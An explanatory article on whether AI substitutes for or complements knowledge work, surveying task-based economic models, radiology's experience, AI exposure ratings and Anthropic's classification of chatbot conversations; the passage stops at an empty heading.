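# Is AI a substitute or a complement for knowledge work? Evidence from task-level studies and the debate over outsourcing judgement

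## What does it mean to say that AI replaces or complements knowledge work?

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, analysis, text, code, advice or decisions, such as the work of accountants, lawyers, programmers and most managers. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, these workers have had ready access to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write, translate, answer questions and produce code. Economists ask whether these programs take over the work or make the people who do it more productive. Another question is whether people who use them hand over judgement that they should keep.

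In economics, a substitute is something whose spread lowers the demand for a person's labour, and a complement is something whose spread raises the value of that labour or the demand for it. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives the examples of self-checkout machines as substitutes for cashiers and autopilots as complements to pilots. "Complement" also has several looser meanings, and writers often cite a study that supports one of them as though it supported another.

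### Tasks and jobs

A task is one unit of activity, such as drafting a contract clause, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Reading a scan is a task, but a radiologist also compares the scan with the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, talks to the other doctors and signs the report. At least one famous forecast went wrong by ignoring this difference. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read images better than they did. Software did become established in medical imaging, yet radiologists are now in short supply, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts. Part of the shortage is due to an ageing population. The case therefore shows only that demand for a job can rise while machines take over some of its tasks, not whether the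 machines contributed to the rise.

Economists' older models had a quantity of labour, a quantity of machinery, and technology that made one or the other more productive. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) point out in *Tasks at work* that in these models, progress that favoured skilled workers always raised the real wages of unskilled workers too, though by less. In fact, the real wages of less-educated Americans stagnated or fell over several decades. The task model instead starts from the tasks needed to make a product and assigns each one to the worker or machine that can do it at the lowest cost. In this model, one invention can remove part of a job and make the rest more valuable. Airport kiosks print the boarding passes that agents used to print, and the same computer systems let those agents find a stranded passenger another flight in seconds.

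The task model made it possible to measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up greatly. Most forecasts about AI rest on this measure, but exposure is not itself a forecast of job loss. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that such measures do not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology, give it a particular task, or dismiss anyone.

### Routine work, and why the old division no longer holds

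*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) brought tasks to the centre of the subject. It defines a task as routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive assembly and the repetitive part of a bank teller's work are routine in this sense. Legal writing, medical diagnosis, persuading a customer and managing staff are not, because nobody could write down the rules. Autor, Levy and Murnane predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks, complement them in non-routine mental tasks, and have little effect on manual work without fixed rules, such as cleaning or driving a truck.

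A single line of algebra holds the mechanism:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour, and β is a fraction between 0 and 1. The bracket adds R and C together, so a unit of computer capital can replace a unit of routine labour, and pay for routine work must fall as computing gets cheaper. The bracket multiplies non-routine labour, so each hour of N produces more as C grows. For example, a lawyer who can search past cases quickly writes a better brief.

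To test the idea, Autor and colleagues took the scores that examiners at the US Department of Labor had given to more than 12,000 occupations and combined them with census and survey data on who held which job between 1960 and 1998. They ranked each kind of task against its 1960 distribution, so the average worker of 1960 scored 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine mental tasks fell by 8.7 points, while analytic tasks without fixed rules rose by 6.8 and interactive ones, such as managing and persuading, by 11.5. The shifts were concentrated in industries that adopted computers quickly, and were small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. They estimated that their model could explain about 60% of the relative shift in demand towards college graduates from 1970 to 1998.

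These figures are observational, since nobody could withhold computers from a matching economy. Workers had also become better educated and more women had taken jobs, and either trend could have changed the mix of tasks even without computers. But neither is likely to be the main cause, because the same changes appeared among men and among women, and at every level of education.

The scheme assumed that machines need explicit rules. Autor and colleagues quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell", and assumed that machines could not yet take over the parts of a skill that people cannot put into words. They noted in a footnote that pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, had played little role so far. Language models descend from that software and learn from examples, so a machine can produce a legal brief without anyone spelling out how to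 write one. Whether someone can write down the rules for a task therefore no longer determines whether a machine can do it.

The 2003 study, which Autor co-wrote, listed medical diagnosis among the tasks that computers would strongly complement. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) write that AI will probably automate many core roles in diagnosis, coding and translation. They still expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most cases, because a tool that works alone has to be almost flawless. A tool that advises an expert can be wrong fairly often and still help, as a stethoscope helps a doctor. That comparison is weak because a stethoscope leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, whereas a language model supplies one, and the doctor then has to notice when it is wrong. Their argument therefore holds only if AI makes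 enough errors to justify keeping a person, and the person can catch them.

### Four meanings of "complement"

People who call AI a complement to knowledge work may mean any of these:

1. Shared work: the person does part of the task and the AI does part.
2. Improvement: the person finishes faster, or with a better result, than she would unaided.
3. Complementary performance: person and AI together do better than either would alone.
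4. Rising demand: employers want more of the person's labour, or pay more for it.

Economists mean only the last of these. "Augmentation" is also ambiguous, because researchers who study chat logs use it for shared work, psychologists often use it for improvement, and economists use it for anything that raises a worker's output per hour.

Working with an AI does not always improve a person's results. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own estimate with the AI's without recognising that the two rest partly on the same information, so she counts that information twice. If the overlap is large enough and the AI is weak, she ends up less accurate than if she had ignored the AI. The paper proves this for an idealised reasoner and reports no experiment, but the mistake it assumes is ordinary overconfidence in a second opinion.

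AI can improve people's work without producing complementary performance, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. On average, the pairs beat the unaided people by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever party was better alone. In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When the task was sorting pictures of birds, the people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Across all the experiments, pairs did better than both parties when the person was stronger alone, and worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. The systems tested are now old, so the percentages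 tell us little about current models, but the bar for complementary performance still rises each time the AI gets better alone.

Output can improve even when people and AI share little of the work. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, which Autor (2026) discusses in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, 453 professionals did short writing tasks from their own fields, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 17 minutes instead of 27 and got better grades. However, their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT text, so the participants added little beyond delivering the text quickly. Noy and Zhang thought it unclear whether this was evidence that AI would displace workers or augment them.

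When a person working with AI outperforms both the person and the AI alone, the employer gets more or better work from each hour, and may respond by buying more hours or fewer. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo show that a technology that helps workers with some of their current tasks can lower their real wages, especially when customers would not buy much more of the product at a lower price. They warn against "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for that reason. Pay also depends on who else can now do the job. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, a reply to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, the economist Joshua Gans observes that expertise commands a premium because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability widely will tend to reduce that premium. Gans does not count this against the tool, just as one would not count the lost privileges of the literate few against universal schooling. But "demand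 for the worker's labour" is ambiguous unless one says which worker, since a newcomer may gain while an experienced worker loses.

The share of AI interactions that are collaborative contains no information about hiring, though people often draw conclusions about demand for workers from it. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) found that 78.7% of 3,364 interaction patterns from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were collaborative, and took this as a challenge to the story of AI as a "job killer". The share also depends on which uses are counted. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), only 12% of the traffic through the company's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, was collaborative, compared with about half of the conversations on its chat website.

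### A junior analyst's week

The four meanings can give different answers about the same job, as this invented example shows. A junior analyst at a consulting firm produces one report a week. She spends 12 hours gathering data, 14 drafting, 8 checking and 6 advising the client. She then starts using an AI system that gathers data and drafts under her direction, which cuts gathering to 2 hours and drafting to 3. Checking rises to 12 hours because she did not write the draft and has to find the source of each figure. She still spends 6 hours advising the client.

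She and the system clearly share the work, and the report now takes 23 hours instead of 40. The time saved depends almost entirely on how long the checking takes. If the system's mistakes were so hard to find that checking took 30 hours, the total would be 41 hours, and sharing the work would slow her down.

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either would alone, so measuring it requires knowing how good the AI's work would be without the person. Suppose an analyst checks an AI's report containing 100 figures, of which she would get 90 right alone and the AI 94. If she corrects two of the AI's errors but changes four correct figures to wrong ones, the report has 92 correct figures, which is better than she would have done alone but worse than the AI. If she corrects four errors and introduces one, it has 97, which is better than either. The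 two cases may feel the same to her.

The firm has ten analysts and sells ten reports a week, which used to take 400 hours and now take 230. Six people can do that. To keep all ten busy, the firm must sell more than seventeen reports a week, and whether clients would order that many depends on how far the price falls and how much they want reports. The firm might also give the 6 hours of client advice to a senior consultant and stop hiring juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) presented managers at 1,435 German firms with a hypothetical hiring decision and randomly varied the complexity of the tasks. The managers saw AI as a substitute for entry-level staff, but when the tasks were complex they were less willing to use it in place of a new hire and wanted more human oversight. They also foresaw smaller reductions among experienced staff, whom the researchers had expected AI to complement.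 These are survey answers, and actual hiring may differ.

### Judgement

The analyst's 12 hours of checking raise the other question, which is about judgement. Judgement means deciding what matters and whether an answer is good enough. In her week it includes choosing which of the client's worries the report should address, which figures look odd enough to trace, and when to stop checking. Economists tend to think AI makes this part of the job more valuable. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models AI tools as replacing skill at carrying work out. In the model, these tools always raise the value of being able to see where a process could start or improve, while the value of other kinds of judgement may rise or fall, depending on the tool. The model assumes that AI replaces skill at carrying work out, and its result concerns what judgement is worth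 to people who exercise it, not whether they keep exercising it. The analyst could become faster, better paid and more in demand even if she had stopped making any decisions herself.

A worker doesn't always lose something by handing over a decision. Nobody thinks less of an accountant for trusting a calculator. The concern is with answers that might be wrong in ways the worker would need to notice, and it is hard to observe whether she is checking for them. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a third of the people who had ChatGPT submitted its first output unedited. They may have read it and correctly judged it good enough, since editing did not improve the others' grades. Or they may not have read it. Either way, they would have submitted the same document in the same few minutes, so a researcher who wants to tell the two apart has to give people some wrong answers and see who objects.

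## When does automating part of a job help the person who does the rest?

The junior analyst handed her drafting to an AI system and kept the checking and the client advice. Whether this helps her depends on how much each hour of that remaining work is now worth and how many hours of it her firm will buy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was optimistic in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that the remaining 10% may grow to fill the day, or there may be less work and fewer people doing it. Economists have proposed several conditions that distinguish these outcomes, and they all use "complement" in its economic sense.

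### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish three effects of technology on the demand for labour. In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks that people used to do. In the productivity effect, production becomes cheaper and expands, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken. In the reinstatement effect, technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with programming and database design.

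They measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

wage bill = value added × labour's share of it

In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of value added equals the fraction of tasks that people still do. If automation cuts that fraction from 60% to 50% in an industry, the wage bill rises only if value added grows by more than 20%. A machine that saves a great deal of money may produce that much growth, but one that is barely cheaper than the worker will not. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which displaced human agents and which most people consider poor.

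Acemoglu and Restrepo also applied the scheme to American industries. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the wage bill per head grew about as fast as productivity, at 2.5% a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year, new tasks added only 0.35%, productivity grew more slowly, and growth in the wage bill per head fell to 1.33% a year. They estimated displacement and new tasks indirectly, by taking the changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, and counting the falls as displacement and the rises as new tasks. The estimates would therefore include the effects of anything else that moved labour's share, such as employers gaining more power over pay.

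New tasks also tend to go to other people. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) reports that workers who do new kinds of work earn a premium because their expertise is scarce. A bookkeeper without that expertise would not benefit.

### Bottlenecks

The three effects describe whole industries. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that tasks within a single job often multiply each other's value, so subtracting the tasks that AI can do is too simple a way to estimate its effect on that job. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer used the seal in 1993 as a model of production in which one bad step ruins the rest.

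Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the arithmetic. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, the quality of each task is a times the hours she gives it, and her output is all the qualities multiplied together. If the firm automates k of the tasks at a quality of θ, she spreads the same hours over the tasks that are left:

output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

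In a simple example, a worker has ten hours for two tasks. Each hour adds one unit of quality to a task, and output is the two qualities multiplied together. Without a machine, she spends five hours on each task and produces 5 × 5 = 25. If a machine does one task as well as she did, she can spend all ten hours on the other and produce 5 × 10 = 50. With a machine half as good as she was, output would still be 25. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The task she keeps is a bottleneck because the value of the machine's work depends on it, so each improvement in the machine makes an hour she spends on that task more valuable.

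Much of this gain comes from assuming that twice the time produces twice the quality. A lawyer who spends ten hours on strategy instead of five probably won't produce a strategy twice as good, and once extra hours stop helping, the firm has no reason to pay for them. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate displacement when tasks complement each other in this way. That is probably right for a surgeon or a trial lawyer, but less so for an office job in which one person does several tasks that don't depend much on each other.

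### How many more reports will clients buy?

Even a worker who has become more valuable per hour can lose her job if the firm needs fewer hours. Suppose a report takes 6 hours of drafting and 4 of judgement, and AI cuts the drafting to 1 hour. Hours per report halve, from 10 to 5. If the price falls in proportion, it halves too, and the number of reports that clients buy depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, so:

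total hours after ÷ total hours before = 0.5 × 2^ε

For a firm that used to sell 100 reports, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Reports sold | Drafting hours | Judgement hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 141 | 566 | 707 (down 29%) |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 (unchanged) |
| 1.5 | 283 | 283 | 1,131 | 1,414 (up 41%) |

In every case, judgement hours rise, because each report still needs four of them and the firm sells more reports, while drafting hours fall. Drafting hours would hold steady only if sales rose sixfold, which takes an elasticity of about 2.6. If partners supply the judgement and juniors do the drafting, AI complements the partners and substitutes for the juniors, whether total hours rise or fall.

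The example assumes that labour is the firm's only cost, the AI is free, wages stay the same, the firm passes on the whole saving to clients, enough people can supply the judgement, and the elasticity stays the same as the price falls. It also assumes that nobody needs extra time to check the AI's draft. The results are sensitive to these assumptions. If the firm passes on only half the saving, the price falls by a quarter, and at an elasticity of 1.5 total hours fall by 23% instead of rising by 41%. If checking adds three hours to each report, hours fall by 11% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 12% at 1.5, both smaller changes than without checking. The elasticity is also hard to estimate. A firm that cuts its price can win clients from its rivals, so demand for its reports may be very elastic even if demand for the whole profession's reports is not.

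### Which part of the job goes

The table shows how many hours firms want, assuming people can supply them. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines who qualifies to do the work. In its model, a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines do not do, and people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do. When automation removes the easy part of a job, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. Automating the hard part has the opposite effects, with more people qualifying, lower pay and higher employment.

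Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled tasks, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and weighing. Over the same period, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

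Autor and Thompson tested the pattern more widely by comparing the tasks listed for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to see lower relative pay and higher employment, and those that lost inexpert tasks saw the reverse. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because employers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming an elasticity above one.

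If they are right, whether AI helps the worker has no single answer even within one occupation, because the occupation can shrink while the people who stay in it earn more. The effect also depends a lot on which part of the job counts as expert. Drafting may be the easy part of a partner's job but the hardest part of a junior's. Krass's summary in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* (2026) gives an example of the expert part disappearing. Satellite navigation removed the need to memorise a city's streets, though London's taxi drivers must still do so for their exam, and many more people now drive passengers for a living.

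### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

AI could also change who does the hard work and who does the routine work. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people. The paper then adds AI agents that are either autonomous, meaning they can do the work as well as advise, or able only to advise.

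An autonomous AI that can solve about the same problems as an ordinary worker competes with ordinary workers. The best experts switch to supervising AI agents, so the remaining workers have to take their problems to less able experts, and the least knowledgeable people end up worse off. If the autonomous AI can solve the problems an expert can, the least knowledgeable people also gain, because they can get cheap help with hard problems, while some of the former experts go back to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. An AI that can only advise mainly helps the least knowledgeable people, because it cannot take their work and it competes with experts to advise them. Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a government that restricted AI to advising would reduce both inequality and output.

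Ide and Talamàs use this to explain why some experiments find that AI helps novices most while other studies find that it favours highly skilled employees. In their account, the experiments mostly concern AI assistants. The explanation is plausible, but their model assumes that a worker always recognises a problem she cannot solve. An AI adviser that confidently gives a novice a wrong answer would be worth less to her than the model implies.

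AI can also change pay without automating any task. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents two models of this. In the first, workers need special expertise to use AI. When more people have that expertise, productivity rises more and wage inequality rises less. In the second, AI tools change which tasks people can do with the skills they already have, and workers move to the tasks that pay best. Productivity then depends heavily on the tasks that few people can do, because these limit overall output, and inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

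AI coding tools can change what a developer is able to do. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between April 2025 and January 2026. Before adopting it, they worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, and this rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption. Some developers probably installed the agent because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so it may not have caused the whole increase. Still, a specialist in Rust, a language that few programmers know well, now has more competitors.

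### Jobs whose tasks are hard to separate

The discussion so far has assumed that a firm can hand one task to a machine without disturbing the others. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, consider how much a firm loses by separating a job's tasks. If it loses little, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over the task, the job narrows, and workers are worse off if customers buy little more when the product's price falls. If the firm loses a lot, the job is a strong bundle, and AI helps the worker with a task that stays in her job.

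Garicano's *The task is not the job* (Silicon Continent, 2026) describes three things that keep a job's tasks together. First, it may be unclear in advance which task a customer will need, as when a routine call about a bill turns into a delicate complaint. Second, doing one task may improve another, so a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Third, when AI drafts and a person signs, it may be hard to tell which of them made a mistake, so clients and regulators want a person who is responsible for the whole job.

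Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks, because customers could book flights online without them. Their employment in the United States is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Those who remain sell planning and advice, and average weekly earnings in the occupation rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Accountants have a strong bundle, because they interpret the law for a particular client and carry legal responsibility for an audit. A 2013 study estimated their probability of automation at 94%, but official projections still show the occupation growing.

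These examples are weak support for the argument because they explain outcomes that were already known, and it is easy to call a bundle strong once the job has survived. The theory will be more useful when someone measures, before AI arrives, how much is lost by separating the tasks. A strong bundle may also protect only the senior worker. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a senior job can survive intact while the less expert job that used to supply the automated task disappears.

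### Radiology since 2016

Radiology is a good test of these theories because reading images looked easy to automate. According to Chicago Booth Review, Geoffrey Hinton expected software to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and ten years have now passed. He was nearly right about narrow tests. In 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, and radiologists' average income reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025).

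Bottlenecks explain part of this. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on activities such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. A reader commenting on Mousa's article objected that the rest includes meals, as well as surgical procedures that not every radiologist performs, so reading images probably takes up more than 36% of a typical radiologist's job.

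Whether automation helps the remaining workers depends more on demand for their work. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at a Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and nobody lost a job. Results came back sooner, doctors ordered more scans, and the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners were also improving, so digital images don't explain all of that growth, but demand for scans clearly had room to grow. Demand may not always keep up with productivity. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a hospital system that introduced AI for finding blood clots in the lungs. Monthly volume per radiologist nearly doubled, while the number of scans rose by 16%. If both figures count the same scans, fewer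 radiologists must have shared them.

West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that radiology is a poor guide to other work, partly because American patients may not legally use AI in place of a radiologist. Malpractice insurers also commonly refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. These rules can explain why a radiologist still signs each report, but not why hospitals want more radiologists than before, since the same rules would apply if demand for scans had stayed flat. Radiology is therefore decent evidence that cheaper scans led to more of them, but weak evidence that hospitals would keep a person on every scan if they were free not to.

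Some of the evidence people cite for the shortage of radiologists is about imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cite the Bay Area's shortage of 600 technologists as evidence that Hinton was wrong, but he had not said machines would do that job.

### When a bottleneck disappears

A bottleneck protects a worker only until a machine can do the last task too. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, shows that automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for people in the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it. In the report example, an AI that also took over the four hours of judgement would leave no hours for the worker, whatever the elasticity. Until then, each improvement in the machine can raise the worker's pay, so high pay among radiologists is poor evidence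 that their jobs are safe.

Firms also have more reason to automate as fewer tasks remain. Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one of a worker's tasks. If she still has nineteen others to do, the firm keeps paying her, but if that task is her last, the firm saves her whole wage. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of one task, than about management consultants. The argument is weaker for AI that can learn many office tasks at once, since a firm then doesn't need a separate investment for each.

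The last task left to a person can stop being a bottleneck even if it still needs a person. AI advice may let many more people do it, and its pay then falls, as the pay of inventory clerks did. Demand may run out, because clients have limited time to read reports. It may also become easier to separate the tasks that make up a job. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano calls this unbundling the real threat to workers, more than automation itself.

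Unbundling has already happened in one area of medical imaging. IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, is allowed to work in the United States without a doctor reading the image. It can be used only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it has to reject blurred photographs and refer those patients to a specialist. Its maker compensates the clinic if the program gets a diagnosis wrong, provided the clinic has followed the rules. If a company offered hospitals the same terms for chest X-rays, and regulators agreed, radiologists would keep the consultations, the procedures and the images that the software rejected.

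## How do researchers decide which tasks AI replaces and which it assists?

To find out which tasks AI takes over and which it only helps with, researchers rate tasks by what AI could do, study records of what people use it for, or ask workers. They need these methods because office work rarely has formal limits on what AI may do alone. By contrast, American regulators allowed the eye-screening program IDx-DR to work without a doctor for only one purpose and one group of patients.

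Researchers need a list of tasks to classify, and most take it from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Its task descriptions are short. For example, a computer systems engineer monitors systems to detect problems, and an online merchant confirms transactions by e-mail.

### Rating tasks by the time AI could save

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings that researchers still use most. They took 19,265 tasks from 1,016 occupations and considered whether a language model would let a person finish each one in half the time or less, at the same quality. Quality counts as the same if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that the worker had used AI. Each task goes into one of four classes:

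- E0, no exposure: AI saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chat tool such as ChatGPT can halve the time by itself.
- E2, exposure through added software: a chat tool cannot halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of the model would.
- E3, exposure through images: the time halves only if the system can also work with images.

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed to AI only if AI could at least halve the time it takes, so a tool that cut an hour's task to forty minutes would not qualify. They set the threshold high partly because they guessed that real savings would be smaller than the raters' estimates.

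An E1 task scores 1 and an E0 task scores 0. Tasks in E2 and E3, which the researchers merge, score one half because someone has to invest in the extra software before it saves time. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with the tasks that O*NET marks as core counting twice as much as supplementary ones.

Suppose the junior analyst's occupation had three core tasks: drafting reports (E1), pulling figures out of clients' accounting systems (E2) and advising clients in person (E0). Suppose it also had two supplementary ones, summarising meetings (E1) and setting up the meeting room (E0). Its score would be:

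(2 × 1 + 2 × ½ + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 8 = 0.5

If the E2 task earned no credit, the score would be 0.375, and if it earned full credit, 0.625.

*GPTs are GPTs* comes from four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The researchers rated many tasks themselves, hired people experienced in reviewing the company's models to rate others, and had GPT-4 rate the whole list. On the human ratings, chat tools alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks, and chat tools with added software could do so for 47%. The treatment of added software affects the count of workers even more. About 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed in this way to chat tools alone. That share rose to 19% when tasks that needed added software counted as half exposed, and up to 49% when they counted fully. The version published in *Science* in 2024 gives 1.8%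 of jobs for chat tools alone and just over 46% when added software counts fully.

These ratings cannot separate replacement from assistance, and Eloundou and colleagues did not intend them to. The same E1 rating may apply to the work of a lawyer who drafts a contract twice as fast with AI and that of a translator whose client no longer needs her. Of the four meanings of "complement", the ratings bear only on improvement, and only on whether it is possible in principle. However, when the researchers checked their labels, they noticed that a task usually crossed the threshold when AI could do its core or nearly all of it. A high score therefore often marks a task that someone could hand over to AI entirely.

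They had older systems in mind, since ChatGPT still ran on the GPT-3.5 family when they rated the tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rated O*NET's tasks again for the systems of 2026. They assumed an AI agent that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office programs through the worker's own accounts, but has no special connection to the employer's internal systems. Seven models with public weights rated the tasks. For each task, each model read relevant news and research passages, along with O*NET's data on the workplace, such as how often the job involves talking face to face. It then split the task into two to five steps and chose the class based on the step that takes the most time. A task that is mostly physical work therefore stays in E0 even if AI could write up the notes afterwards.

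The scores changed a great deal for some occupations. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The researchers weighted the seven models' answers in these scores to fit records of how people use Claude. With that weighting, 30.1 million American workers (23%) are in occupations that score above 0.5. Without it, the number is 39 million, and on the 2023 ratings it is 36.2 million.

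Six of the seven new models put more tasks into E1 than GPT-4 had, so the new ratings do not imply that AI could do less in 2026 than in 2023. But the new models gave far less credit for software that nobody had built. They placed only 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes that depend on added software or images, compared with 41% for GPT-4.

### Sorting conversations

Companies can see which tasks people give their chatbots. Anthropic has published the largest series of such records, the Anthropic Economic Index, since early 2025. For a typical edition, it samples a million conversations from its chat website and a million records from its programming interface, all from a single week. A Claude model, rather than a researcher, reads each one and picks the O*NET task that best fits it. The list of tasks is too long to choose from at once, so the model starts with broad groups and narrows them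 down to one task. In November 2025, the most common match was modifying software to correct errors, accounting for 6% of chat conversations and 10% of the programming interface's records.

The model also decides which of five patterns the exchange follows. Anthropic counts two of them as automation:

- Directive: the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
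- Feedback loop: Claude does the task and the user reports back as needed, for example by asking for a more casual e-mail.

It counts the other three as augmentation:

- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on something together over several rounds.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Validation: the user asks Claude to comment on work she has done herself.

Someone who asks Claude to explain a tax rule counts as augmented even if she would otherwise have paid an accountant to explain it.

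The shares for chat and for the programming interface differ so much that an average of them would mean little.

| Data from | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Chat: directive only | Programming interface: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | not yet measured |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | about 75% |

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) offered two explanations for why automation overtook augmentation in chat in August 2025. Better models might get more tasks right at the first attempt, which would put the people who do those tasks at risk. Or users might have learned to delegate, in which case workers who adapt well would become more valuable. The share of conversations about writing new code also doubled to 8.6% while debugging fell, which is consistent with both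 explanations. Part of the rise in automation came from a change of classifier, because the previous Claude model put automation at 45% instead of 49% for the same conversations.

Three months later the lead had reversed. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026 suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to go back and forth with Claude more. Augmentation in chat then edged up to 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of March 2026 found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate and much less likely to hand over whole tasks, although Anthropic had expected experienced users to delegate more. Their conversations also succeeded more often. They may have learned how to get good results, or those who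 got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

Coding, the most common use, has been moving from the chat website to Claude Code, which reaches the models through the API. The chat figures therefore increasingly leave out many of the tasks that are easiest to delegate, so people may be delegating more even though those figures have held steady.

In data from the programming interface, the automation share fell sharply in February 2026, but the augmentation share rose only slightly, so many more records must have fitted none of the five patterns. This is probably because Claude Code splits one job into many small calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call separately. One call may look like neither delegation nor collaboration, even when a developer delegated the whole job with a single instruction.

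### How much the AI decides

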